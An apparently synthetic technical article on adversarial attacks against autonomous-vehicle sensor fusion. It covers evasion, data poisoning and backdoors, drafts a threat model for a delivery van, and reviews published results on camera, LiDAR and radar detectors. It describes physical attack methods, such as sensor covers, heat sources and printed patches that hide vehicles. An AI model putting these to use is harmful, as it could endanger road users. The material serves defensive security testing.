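# Adversarial attacks on data-fusion systems through their inputs and training data

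## What a fusion system does and how its data can be turned against it

A data-fusion system combines measurements from several sources into one estimate that should be more accurate, more complete or more dependable than any single source could give. Aircraft combine satellite positioning with motion sensors to work out their position and tilt. Automated road vehicles use fusion both to find the objects around them and to find their own position.

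Engineers fuse data from different sensors because the sensors fail in different conditions. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate cameras poor in rain and fog. They rate LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. However, radar is too coarse to tell one kind of object from another reliably, and only the camera records colour. A vehicle that carries all three has some usable data in most weather.

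That case concerns weather and wear. It assumes that nobody is trying to make the sensors wrong.

### One scene through the system

A car is driving on a wet road at dusk, with a van stopped in its lane 40 m ahead. The camera produces a flat image with enough colour and texture for a neural network to recognise a van, but it does not measure distance directly. The LiDAR produces a point cloud, a list of three-dimensional coordinates where its pulses met a surface. The radar sends out radio waves and measures the range, bearing and speed of whatever reflects them.

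A detector turns all this into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "van" and a confidence score. A separate position filter combines satellite positioning with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and orientation. This is usually a form of Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the vehicle's motion and then corrects the prediction with each new satellite fix.

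Planning software uses the boxes and the position to pick a path, and control software brakes and steers to follow it. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If the van is missing from the list of boxes, the planner has no data that would make it brake for the van.

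### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Designers can merge the sensors' data at different points on the way from raw measurement to box. Wei and colleagues describe a detector with three functions. An encoder *E* turns data into features, the numerical summaries that a network learns to compute. A decoder *H* turns features into an output such as a list of boxes. A fusion function *G* merges whatever it receives. If *D*₁ to *D*ₙ are the raw data from *n* sensors and *Z* is the final output, the level of fusion is simply the place of *G* in the order:

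- Early fusion: *Z* = *H*(*E*(*G*(*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ)))
- Mid-level fusion: *Z* = *H*(*G*(*E*(*D*₁), …, *E*(*D*ₙ)))
- Late fusion: *Z* = *G*(*H*(*E*(*D*₁)), …, *H*(*E*(*D*ₙ)))

In an early-fusion system, software matches each LiDAR point on the van to a pixel in the image and attaches the image information to that point. A single network then processes the combined data. PointPainting, a 2020 method, does nearly the same by attaching to each point the class scores that an image network gave to the matching pixel. Some researchers place it between early and mid-level fusion because class scores are no longer raw data. The matching depends on calibration, meaning exact knowledge of how the sensors sit relative to each other, and *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) describes early methods as highly sensitive to it. If the camera's angle slips by one degree, the match is off by about 70 cm at a distance of 40 m.

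Mid-level fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and merges the features. BEVFusion, a widely used camera-LiDAR detector, puts both sets of features on a common grid that represents the ground seen from above, so the van's image and LiDAR features fall in the same cells. Wei and colleagues call this level the most widely used, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that it tolerates calibration errors better than early fusion. It is harder to review for security because training determines how much the output depends on each sensor, and no engineer writes that dependence down.

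In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and a final step reconciles the detectors' lists of boxes. One common rule projects the LiDAR's box for the van into the camera image and accepts the pair if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set threshold. Late fusion is modular and fairly easy to inspect. It also depends heavily on each detector performing well on its own, as *RadarXFormer* (2026) observes of radar-camera systems. If the van leaves only faint evidence in each sensor's data, every detector may discard that evidence before the final step.

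These labels are not used consistently. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "late fusion" for a model that joins radar and camera features after separate encoders, which would be mid-level fusion under the equations above. Someone assessing a system should check what it merges, and where, before inferring anything from the label.

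### Two range sensors in numbers

The simplest fusion system needs no neural network. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the van. Sensor A has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, and sensor B has errors with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance, the variance being the square of the standard deviation:

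*w*_A = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

*w*_B = (1/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

This is inverse-variance weighting. The fused estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.89 m, so combining the two sensors is slightly more accurate than using the good one alone.

If an adversary makes sensor A read 3 m too far, the fused estimate moves by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 m. The same error in sensor B moves it by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 m. The weights reflect expected noise and don't account for deliberate tampering. Sensor A has the larger weight because it is precise in ordinary use, but that precision is no evidence that it is hard to spoof. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.89 m, even when the attack on sensor A has shifted the estimate by 2.4 m.

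Comparing the two readings would be only a limited defense. The difference between unaltered readings has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 m, so a gap of 3 m or more occurs by chance about 18% of the time. A larger gap would show that something was wrong but not which sensor was at fault. An adversary who shifts both readings by 3 m also moves the estimate by the full 3 m without widening the gap.

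In a car with only sensor A, the same attack would shift the estimate by 3 m, so adding sensor B reduces the shift to 2.4 m. But adding sensor B also allows an adversary who can reach only that sensor, and who otherwise would have no influence, to shift the estimate by 0.6 m.

A Kalman filter similarly weighs its own prediction against the new measurement at every time step, based on expected noise. Learned detectors can also rely more on one source than another, although they have no pair of weights that an engineer can simply read. In the five camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested, disturbing the camera did far more harm than disturbing the radar. They attribute much of the difference to the models' strong dependence on camera features.

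### Accidental and adversarial shift

A learned model's accuracy is usually measured on data that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference, accidental or deliberate, between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

Fog, a dead camera and a bent sensor mount are all accidental shifts. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how such accidents affect six camera-LiDAR detectors by simulating 16 kinds of corruption, at three levels of severity, on the validation set of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. A detector's resilience score is the percentage of its clean-data accuracy that it keeps under corruption. Averaged over all the corruptions, the score ranged from 54.88% for BEVFusion to 67.17% for CMT. Clean accuracy was a poor guide to resilience. Is-Fusion, the most accurate detector on clean data, kept only 62.10%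 of its accuracy.

Two patterns in those results matter for security. Losing some camera views or some LiDAR returns had little effect alone, but losing both together cut accuracy substantially. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise reports larger losses when both modalities are corrupted. Damage also did not always increase steadily with severity. The detectors' performance held steady as simulated visibility fell from 300 m to 150 m, then dropped sharply at 50 m, so a test that stopped at moderate fog would have missed the failure.

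An adversarial shift is the worst change that an adversary can make within a budget. Write *x* for the data from all the sensors, *y* for the true state of the scene, *f* for the fusion system, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the truth. Let *δ* be the change to the data. Testing under accidental shift estimates an average, with *δ* drawn from some distribution *P* of weather and faults:

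average over *δ* ~ *P* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

The adversary's problem is a maximum over the set Δ of allowed changes:

max over *δ* ∈ Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

The set Δ expresses the perturbation budget. In a fusion system, *δ* has a part for each sensor, and if an adversary can reach only the LiDAR, the camera and radar parts are zero. When an attack adds or deletes LiDAR points, the plus sign is shorthand, and the maximum is taken over all altered point clouds that the budget permits. In the example of the two range sensors, if the budget allows a shift of at most 3 m on one sensor, the largest displacement an adversary can cause is 2.4 m, by shifting sensor A's reading.

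The average effect of a set of input changes can never exceed the maximum, so a small average effect doesn't rule out a large one. With high-dimensional data, the gap between the two can be enormous. A linear classifier changes its answer when the input crosses a flat boundary, and an adversary moves the input straight toward that boundary. In *d* dimensions, random noise runs almost parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√*d* of its length pointing across it, so it has to be about √*d* times as large as the adversary's change to alter the answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough.

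Liu and colleagues ran BEVFusion on camera images of 704 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image contains about 540,000 numbers. A linear classifier on such images could withstand random noise hundreds of times larger than the smallest chosen change that makes it misclassify, because this ratio scales with the square root of the number of values, here about 735. The attacker does not need to control every dimension. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a worst-case change confined to a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions has to be only about 10 times larger than the smallest unrestricted change.

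These theorems cover classifiers and changes of a given overall size. They do not cover detectors that draw boxes from images and point clouds, so they explain why the gap exists but do not measure it for any particular vehicle. Later experience is consistent with the theorems. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a history of defences that did well against weak adversaries and then failed against stronger attacks.

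Adversaries can also coordinate the errors they introduce. Independent faults in two sensors usually disagree and partly cancel, but adversaries can choose errors that agree and can keep them the same sign for as long as they like.

A detector that fails under an accidental fault is also vulnerable to any attacker who can cause that fault. If it fails when a camera dies, for example, anyone who can cover the lens can make it fail. Zhou and colleagues count ordinary blur among their camera attacks, although dirt on a lens has much the same effect.

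### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An adversary can interfere while the model is in use, while it is being trained, or at both times.

An evasion attack makes a trained model give a wrong output by changing its input, without altering the model itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, credits Cao and colleagues with the first physical attack of this kind on camera and LiDAR together, in 2021. They 3D-printed an object whose shape deceived both sensors, and every fusion detector they tested missed it. The survey also lists a 2024 attack in which one object deceived camera, LiDAR and radar.

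Poisoning changes the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. For example, an adversary with access to the labels, the training records of what each scene contains, could delete the boxes around a large share of the cyclists. The camera, LiDAR and radar recordings would still be genuine and agree with each other, but the model would learn not to report cyclists. Extra sensors would give no protection, because the same label is used for all of them.

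A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. It takes more work than other poisoning because the adversary has to alter the training data and later put the trigger in front of the sensors. In *MOBA* (2025), the trigger is a patch on a vehicle that changes the LiDAR data, and the poisoned training examples have the vehicle's bounding box removed. The method extends to camera-LiDAR fusion, where the model learns to respond to the trigger in the LiDAR data even though the camera images are clean. *BadFusion* (2024) instead attacks a fusion detector with a trigger in the camera images.

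### Protection, or more ways in

Fusion can help protect a system because an adversary who deceives the camera still has to deal with the LiDAR and the radar, which work on different physical principles, and any contradiction between the sensors is a chance to notice the attack. But Khan and colleagues argue that the system also comes to depend on the rule that reconciles conflicting sensors, and that a successful attack on this rule turns redundancy into a point of failure.

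Published results support both the view that using several sources protects a system and the view that it gives an adversary more ways in. Vassilev and colleagues cite papers in which multimodal models resisted attacks better, and others in which attacks on all modalities at once succeeded against such models. They list the testing of multimodal models as an open challenge. Most of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' review attack a single kind of sensor, and only a few attack the fusion step. There is therefore no general answer yet. For a particular system, the answer depends on which sources the adversary can reach, how much each one affects the output, and whether anything checks them against one another.

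## Writing down what the adversary can change

Before running any tests, a security team has to write a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim such as "the detector found 95% of pedestrians under attack" means very little, because the attacker may have had anything from a sticker and two minutes to full control of the LiDAR. Mathematically, the threat model defines the set Δ of allowed changes.

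### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Most of the vocabulary comes from the NIST taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three adversary goals. An integrity violation makes the model produce outputs that serve the adversary. An availability breakdown stops users from getting timely and reliable results. A privacy compromise exposes training data or details of the model, which an adversary can use to prepare a stronger attack.

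"Integrity violation" is too broad to test. For an object detector, it covers hiding a real object, inventing one, misplacing one or misclassifying one, and each needs a numerical threshold for success. For example, "hide a pedestrian" might become "a pedestrian within 30 m is missing from the list of boxes for 10 frames in a row". Availability should be included too, because a correct box is useless if it arrives too late for the vehicle to brake. The studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include attacks that slow a LiDAR detector down.

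The taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the model and its training data, and Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the defences. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. The threat model should cover both the model and its defences, because it is easy to give a tester the model's weights and forget to mention the consistency check that runs after it.

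The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of training data, the model, test data and source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which marks whether the adversary can alter training labels. For a fusion system, "test data control" is too coarse because it covers both a sticker on a road sign and a compromised cable, which require different tests. The taxonomy is also independent of modality and classifies LiDAR under images. A fusion threat model therefore needs four more fields: access, budget, duration, and the sources that the adversary can change at the same time.

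### Seven points of entry

The scene itself is the easiest part of the system's input for an adversary to reach. Anyone can put an object beside a public road, but it has to be in the sensors' line of sight, passers-by may notice it, and the vehicle drives past it in a few seconds. The object can be simple. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) misled LiDAR with ordinary mirrors, whereas earlier work had mostly used injected laser pulses or custom-made objects.

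An adversary can also send a signal directly into a sensor, as in LiDAR spoofing or interference with satellite positioning. These attacks face tighter physical limits. Khan and colleagues point out that a light beam weakens and scatters over distance, that automotive cameras filter out much of the infrared, and that a beam that is too strong can saturate the image and lower the detector's confidence in the false object. A false LiDAR pulse must also arrive at the right moment to appear at the chosen range.

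An adversary needs physical contact with the vehicle to alter the sensor housing. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study scratches on camera lenses in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. A mechanic could mistake such scratches for ordinary wear. A scratch moves with the camera and affects the same part of every frame, so the adversary can't move it to target a particular pedestrian once the vehicle has left.

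Clocks and calibration are less obvious targets because the measurements remain genuine and the fusion system pairs them wrongly. A clock offset causes a position error equal to the offset multiplied by the relative speed, so an offset of 50 ms misplaces an object approaching at 20 m/s by 1 m and has no effect on a stationary scene. The position error caused by wrong calibration grows with distance.

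Optics no longer constrain an adversary who can alter data on the link between sensor and computer. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them. The false data must still arrive on time and in the expected format. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) adds that fusion limits an adversary inside one sensor, who has only partial information about the scene and may not know what the other sensors report. In that study, camera-only attacks had limited effect on multi-sensor vehicles, and the LiDAR was the critical component. Zhou and colleagues later found that the camera was the weak point of their camera-radar models, so a team should not assume that another system's ranking of sensors applies to its own.

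For training data, the main limits are how many recordings the adversary can alter and whether they can also change the labels. If a backdoor's trigger has to appear in the scene, the physical limits of the scene apply too.

The last point of entry is the model supplier. A developer who starts from a pre-trained model inherits whatever the supplier put into it, which Vassilev and colleagues warn may include malicious code. Physical constraints barely limit what the supplier can change. The model only has to pass the customer's acceptance tests, and tests that do not contain a backdoor's trigger will not detect it.

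### Metres, points and frames

Research on image classifiers often sets the adversary's budget in pixel values. A typical budget lets the adversary change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. This suits an adversary on the camera's data link, who can change every pixel. Someone at the roadside cannot, but can hold up a panel and change the pixels it covers by any amount. For this person, the budget allows changes to too many pixels and limits the change to each one too tightly. A pixel budget also has no meaning for a LiDAR point or a satellite fix.

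In a camera image that is 704 pixels wide and spans 70 degrees, a square panel with 0.5 m sides is about 25 pixels wide at 10 m and 6 pixels wide at 40 m. The area it covers in the image therefore grows sixteenfold as the vehicle approaches from 40 m to 10 m. LiDAR returns change similarly, so if the panel returns 160 points at 10 m, it returns about 10 at 40 m. The adversary has the same panel at both distances, so a budget in metres stays constant.

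Point counts matter because they limit which objects a spoofer can imitate. Ten false points might pass for a small object at 40 m, but at 10 m a real one would return far more. The number of frames measures how long an attack persists. A van travelling at 10 m/s and recording 10 frames per second takes 3 seconds to get from 40 m to 10 m away from the panel, which gives the adversary 30 frames. Tracking software usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it, so an attack that works in only one of those frames may not change what the vehicle does.

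The adversary's budget should also include money and time. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports a camera attack that costs less than US$50 and takes a few tens of seconds to deploy. If a threat model excludes physical attacks as too expensive, it should include a cost estimate to compare with that figure.

### What 48 published studies cover

A threat model can draw on published attacks, many of which Khan and colleagues counted in their April 2026 review. They searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions and found 124 candidate papers. After screening the abstracts, restricting the dates to 2019–2025 and reading the full texts, they kept 48 peer-reviewed studies. The review covers only road vehicles, and its counts reflect what researchers chose to publish, not what attackers are likely to do.

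By those counts, 41 of the 48 studies manipulate the input, 7 target the processing algorithms and 6 target fusion. These add up to 54, so some studies must have more than one label. The review's table sorts the studies differently, into 17 on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on fusion. The three single-sensor groups also add up to 41, but the text cites two of the camera studies as examples of processing-level attacks. The four papers it cites as examples of fusion-stage attacks do not appear in the table. The figure of 41 is therefore best read as "most of the 48 studies" rather than as an exact count.

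For fusion, the number of studies that change several sources is more informative. In the table, only four of the seven fusion studies attack more than one source, while the other three attack a single source (the camera, the LiDAR or satellite positioning). The text also lists four coordinated attacks, but it includes a study that the table classes as LiDAR-only and leaves out one that the table marks as camera and LiDAR.

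Classifying attacks by the adversary's knowledge needs similar care. Khan and colleagues report that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar attacks rely on white-box assumptions. They take this as a sign that cameras are easier to attack in practice. However, in their text they list two LiDAR studies as grey-box and two camera studies as white-box. They also describe LiDAR attacks as interference with the sensor, but in their table they mark 8 of the 17 LiDAR studies as manipulating physical objects or surroundings. A security team that wrote "LiDAR attacks require full knowledge of the model" into its threat model would be treating an assumption researchers made for convenience as a limit on the adversary.

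The shortage of multi-sensor studies has a similar explanation. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the cost of synchronised equipment and to researchers' lack of access to commercial fusion software. Some of these obstacles would also hinder a criminal, but leaving an object by the road or sticking a cover on a sensor requires no synchronisation, because the object or cover stays in place.

### Access assumptions go out of date

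Two studies from 2026 show how quickly a sensible assumption about access can fail.

Most earlier attacks on thermal cameras, which form an image from heat, targeted fixed surveillance cameras and required attackers to alter their own appearance, for instance by wearing hot or cold patches. *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, drops that requirement. Its adversary places a heat source by the roadside or on a vehicle ahead and never touches the victim's hardware, software or model. The adversary learns what it needs from public manuals and tests on a similar camera.

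The attack targets the image processing that happens before the detector. A thermal camera compresses thousands of heat levels into the 256 grey levels that a detector normally receives. In a scene with widely varying temperatures, adding a strong heat source can use up so much of that grey range that a pedestrian loses contrast. The camera also recalibrates itself periodically, and heat during recalibration can leave a false shape in later images.

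The researchers tested three cameras, three detectors and two models that fuse thermal and ordinary images. Mean average precision, a standard score for object detection from 0 to 1, fell by up to 50% for pedestrian detection and by 45% in the fusion models. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attack made the system miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and detect false obstacles in up to 91%. Changes to the signal processing cut the 50% loss to 4%, so a manufacturer that knows about the weakness can repair it.

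The conference slides for *The Heat is On* list the duration of the heat source among the things the adversary controls. A threat model should give both this duration and how long the effect lasts, because the two can differ. Some of the false obstacles appeared minutes after the attack had ended, when anyone sent to inspect the road might have found nothing.

The other study describes an attack that requires physical access to the vehicle. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports on the Perspective-Shift Attack, which academic researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec symposium in August. The attacker puts a particular tape over a LiDAR or a camera. As Laskov points out, though, both sensors are on the outside of the car and few owners check them for tape. His account gives no success rates, so it does not establish how much damage the tape does.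 But it undermines the assumption that interfering with LiDAR takes special electronics, and it shows that an attacker can tamper in the same way with two sensors that are supposed to check each other.

Every access assumption in a threat model should list a date and a source. The team should review the assumption when the vehicle gets a new sensor or supplier, and when someone publishes an easier way to get that access.

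### A threat model for a delivery van

Suppose a company runs an automated delivery van on fixed city routes at up to 10 m/s. A mid-level fusion detector combines camera, LiDAR and radar. A separate position filter combines satellite positioning with inertial readings and corrects the result by matching LiDAR data to a map. The van is 2 m wide and its lane is 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. The budget figures below are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each of them.

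| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a pedestrian within 30 m for 10 frames in a row; invent an obstacle that stops the van; misplace the van by more than 0.75 m; misclassify a pedestrian as a fixed object |
| Knowledge | Grey-box: knows the sensor types, the model's architecture and the defences, but not the parameters. Repeat the tests white-box as a worst case |
| Access | Any point along the route; the outside of the parked van for two minutes. No access to cables or software while the compartment is locked |
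| Budget | One object up to 1 m across; up to 200 LiDAR points added or removed per frame; one cover per sensor; a satellite position error of up to 5 m |
| Duration | 30 frames for a roadside object; a full working day for a cover; up to 10 minutes for satellite interference |
| Review | Every six months, and after any change of sensor, supplier or route |

Training data and the model supplier need a second page, because none of these roadside limits apply to them. Leaving out the cables also depends on the lock. If outside mechanics service the van, the data link has to go back on the list of what the adversary can change.

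Four sources give 15 possible combinations. The team can treat them differently, but it needs a reason for each one it postpones or leaves out.

| Sources changed | Test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four alone | Yes | Shows how far each source can move the output |
| Camera and LiDAR | Yes | One person can cover both during a single delivery stop |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | Yes | Researchers have already deceived all three with one object |
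| LiDAR and satellite | Yes | LiDAR map matching is the main check on a false satellite position |
| Camera, LiDAR and satellite | Yes | Covers stay on all day, so any satellite interference overlaps with them |
| Camera and radar; LiDAR and radar | Second round | The three-sensor test permits these changes, but its search may miss them |
| LiDAR, radar and satellite; all four | Second round | Requires satellite interference while the van passes a prepared object |
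| Camera and satellite; radar and satellite; camera, radar and satellite | Not separately | Neither camera nor radar corrects the position in this van |

The last row would change if the engineers began to use lane markings from the camera to correct the van's position.

Testing only the four single sources would make the plan shorter, but it would miss attacks on more than one source at once. Safety engineers often plan for one fault at a time because independent faults rarely coincide. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that the camera and LiDAR both fail is 1 in a million. But if 1 in 1,000 is the chance that somebody tampers with the parked van, the chance of losing both may be close to 1 in 1,000, because a person who has come to cover the camera can cover the LiDAR too. Multiplying the two probabilities would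 then understate the risk by a factor of up to a thousand.

A system can also score perfectly under the single-source plan yet fail completely when an adversary changes two sources. For example, a system might estimate the distance to a pedestrian 20 m ahead by taking the middle of the camera, LiDAR and radar readings. Changing any one reading to 35 m leaves the result at 20 m, but changing any two to 35 m makes the result 35 m. A check that discards the outlier would then remove the only correct reading.

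Khan and colleagues found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether the fusion step withstands that attack.

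## Testing the system with one sensor manipulated

A security team can start by manipulating one sensor at a time while the others give accurate readings. If fusion protects the system, the accurate sensors should keep the output close to the truth, but in many published tests they do not.

### How one bad sensor can outweigh good ones

A mid-level fusion detector mixes the features from its sensors inside the network. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explain the mixing with a small model that has two camera features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and three LiDAR features, *b*₁ to *b*₃. Each fused feature *c*ᵢ is a weighted sum of all five:

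*c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*a*₂ + *w*ᵢ₃*b*₁ + *w*ᵢ₄*b*₂ + *w*ᵢ₅*b*₃

If an adversary alters part of the image so that *a*₁ becomes *a*₁ + Δ, each fused feature shifts by *w*ᵢ₁Δ. The LiDAR features are still correct, but the later layers receive only the fused features. The attack has no effect if the fusion step ignores *a*₁.

A manipulated sensor can do more harm than a missing one, even if its weight is small, because the damage depends on the weight multiplied by the size of the change in the sensor's evidence. Suppose a detector reports a van whenever the score 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* is above 0.5, where *a* is the camera evidence and *b* the LiDAR evidence. Both equal 1 when the van is in plain view, so the score is 1. If the camera fails and *a* drops to 0, the score is 0.7 and the detector still reports the van. But a learned network usually has no rule that keeps *a* between 0 and 1. An adversary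 who finds an image pattern that drives *a* to −2 lowers the score to 0.1, and the detector misses the van even though *b* is still 1.

The model learns its weights from recordings in which the sensors nearly always agree, so it has few examples of how to resolve conflicts between them. It may come to depend on whichever sensor is usually most informative. In camera-radar models this tends to be the camera, because images are dense and the radar data in nuScenes are sparse. Zhou and colleagues point out that such detectors commonly look for candidate objects in the image first and then keep only the radar returns that match a candidate. This filter removes many false radar returns, but it can also remove a genuine return from a car that the camera missed.

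A model can rely mostly on one sensor and still be easier to attack through another. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) took 600 samples from a driving dataset and paired every image with every LiDAR recording, so that the two sensors usually showed different scenes. AVOD, the camera-LiDAR detector they tested, still correctly drew 91% of the boxes expected from the LiDAR data, which showed that it favoured the LiDAR. But when they made small, carefully chosen changes to only the image, AVOD stopped detecting 94% of the vehicles it had detected before.

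### The runs to compare

The one-modality test raises the manipulation of one sensor in steps, from nothing up to the limit in the threat model and a little beyond it. The resulting curve shows how quickly accuracy falls. It does not show whether the other sensors helped, and for that the team needs reference runs on the same scenes. For the camera of the delivery van, the full set would be:

| Run | Camera | LiDAR and radar | What the score provides |
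|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Genuine | Genuine | The starting point |
| Attacked | Manipulated | Genuine | The result under test |
| Camera removed | No data | Genuine | The cost of losing the camera |
| Camera-only model | Manipulated | Not used | The damage without any help from other sensors |
| LiDAR-radar model | Not used | Genuine | What the sound sensors can achieve by themselves |

If the attacked system scores lower than it does with the camera removed, false images do more harm than missing ones. The van would then do better to ignore the camera, if it could tell that something was wrong. If the attacked system scores no higher than the camera-only model, the extra sensors have given no protection. If it scores lower than the LiDAR-radar model, fusion has worsened a result that the unmanipulated sensors could have achieved alone.

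The "camera removed" run can give too low a reference score if the model was never trained with a missing camera, because it may handle a blank image badly. The attacked score then looks better than it should. In that case, the separately trained LiDAR-radar model is a fairer reference. The team should also optimise the attack afresh for the camera-only model, because a pattern tuned to the fusion model may not work on another network, which would make the camera-only model look more robust than it is.

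The team repeats these tests for the LiDAR and the radar. It should also measure whether the attack achieves the goals in the threat model, such as making a pedestrian go undetected for 10 frames in a row, because mAP averages over many objects and can hide a failure to detect the one that matters. The team can easily add the swapped recordings that Park and colleagues used, which need no attack software and quickly show which sensor the output follows.

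### Blurred cameras and altered radar

Zhou and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first systematic evaluation of camera-radar fusion under attack. They tested five pre-trained models on nuScenes data: two object detectors (RADIANT and CRN) and three models that estimate the distance to each point in the image (RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN).

The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral), four motion blurs (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational) and the distortion caused by an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations gave the radar points false distances, added ghost points or removed genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues applied each perturbation at three strengths and never altered the camera and the radar together. The detectors' mAP under vertical motion blur, and under the strongest version of each radar perturbation,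 was:

| Manipulation | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tests, no attack | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Vertical blur, weakest | 0.290 | 0.407 |
| Vertical blur, middle | 0.272 | 0.361 |
| Vertical blur, strongest | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Radar tests, no attack | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Ghost points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.372 | 0.537 |

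The strongest vertical blur reduced each detector's mAP by about 25%. The most damaging radar perturbation reduced it by 4% for RADIANT and 8% for CRN. These percentages are safer to compare than the raw scores because the two sets of tests start from different baselines, which Zhou and colleagues do not explain. Without any attack, CRN scores 0.473 in one set and 0.575 in the other. Very small differences are best ignored. For example, adding 10% ghost points slightly raised the mAP of both detectors, which is probably noise.

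The models that estimate distance were affected more. Zhou and colleagues report that even the weakest vertical blur increased the error by 251%, but that figure is only for Cam&mmWave, the worst affected of the three. The same blur increased the other two models' errors by between 37% and 104%. Radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised the three models' errors by 13% to 21%.

An adversary may be able to cause more than the 25% loss through the camera, because the distortions tested were generic. A blur filter degrades the image in a fixed way, and nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage. In the example of the van's score, blur pushes the camera evidence towards 0, while an attacker who optimises the change tries to push it to −2. Park and colleagues measured this difference on AVOD. A patch they had optimised to work on any vehicle hid 64% of the vehicles they applied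 it to, while a patch of random noise in the same place hid none.

Zhou and colleagues also altered only the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes vehicle. If they scored detections all around the car, as is usual with this dataset, the five unaltered cameras kept the score up, which would explain why the losses level off. Under seven of the eight camera perturbations, RADIANT's mAP ends between 0.270 and 0.272, and under six of them CRN's ends between 0.352 and 0.358. Such different distortions probably lead to nearly the same score because each makes the front image useless. The overall loss of 25% could then hide a near-total failure to detect objects straight ahead, which are the ones the car has to brake for. A separate score for the front view would show whether this happened, but the published tables do not include one.

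A detector that loses less than 3% of its mAP when 70% of its radar points disappear probably relies little on the radar, so it has little to fall back on when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues set the strength of the ghost-point attack by the number of points but did not search for the most harmful positions, which an adversary would do.

The tests are good evidence that these five models depend on the camera. However, they include no run with a sensor removed and no single-sensor model, so they cannot show whether adding radar made the models more robust than a camera alone.

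### Optimised images and printed patches

Attacks on the camera input of camera-LiDAR models are older, and most use optimisation. The 94% result on AVOD comes from a white-box attack in which the adversary can change any pixel, so it assumes access to the camera's data link. The same attack hid 97% of pedestrians and cyclists. Park and colleagues also made AVOD report vehicles that were not there, with 89% success, but this took more than four times as much distortion per pixel. They attribute the difference to AVOD's reliance on LiDAR.

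Cheng and colleagues used patterns that an adversary could print to attack six camera-LiDAR models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer. They had full knowledge of each model and did not alter the LiDAR data.

The researchers first mapped which parts of the image most affected each model's detections. An optimiser could change any pixel but was penalised for the total area it changed, so it kept only the changes that lowered the detection scores most. In four of the fusion models the sensitive pixels lay mainly on vehicles and pedestrians. In the other two, BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, they covered the whole scene, including empty road.

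A patch on the road reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.886 to 0.553, while none of the other four fusion models changed by more than 1.4%. The first drop is the largest of the six, but the paper's abstract reports it without naming the model, so readers can easily take it for a typical result. The test used a single scene in which the car stands at a traffic light. Cheng and colleagues made the patch from the first half of that recording and tested it on the second half.

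A patch attached to a vehicle worked on all six models. The target vehicle's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the detection threshold of 0.3, while the models still detected other objects almost as well as before. If the target were one object among many, such an attack would barely change mean average precision.

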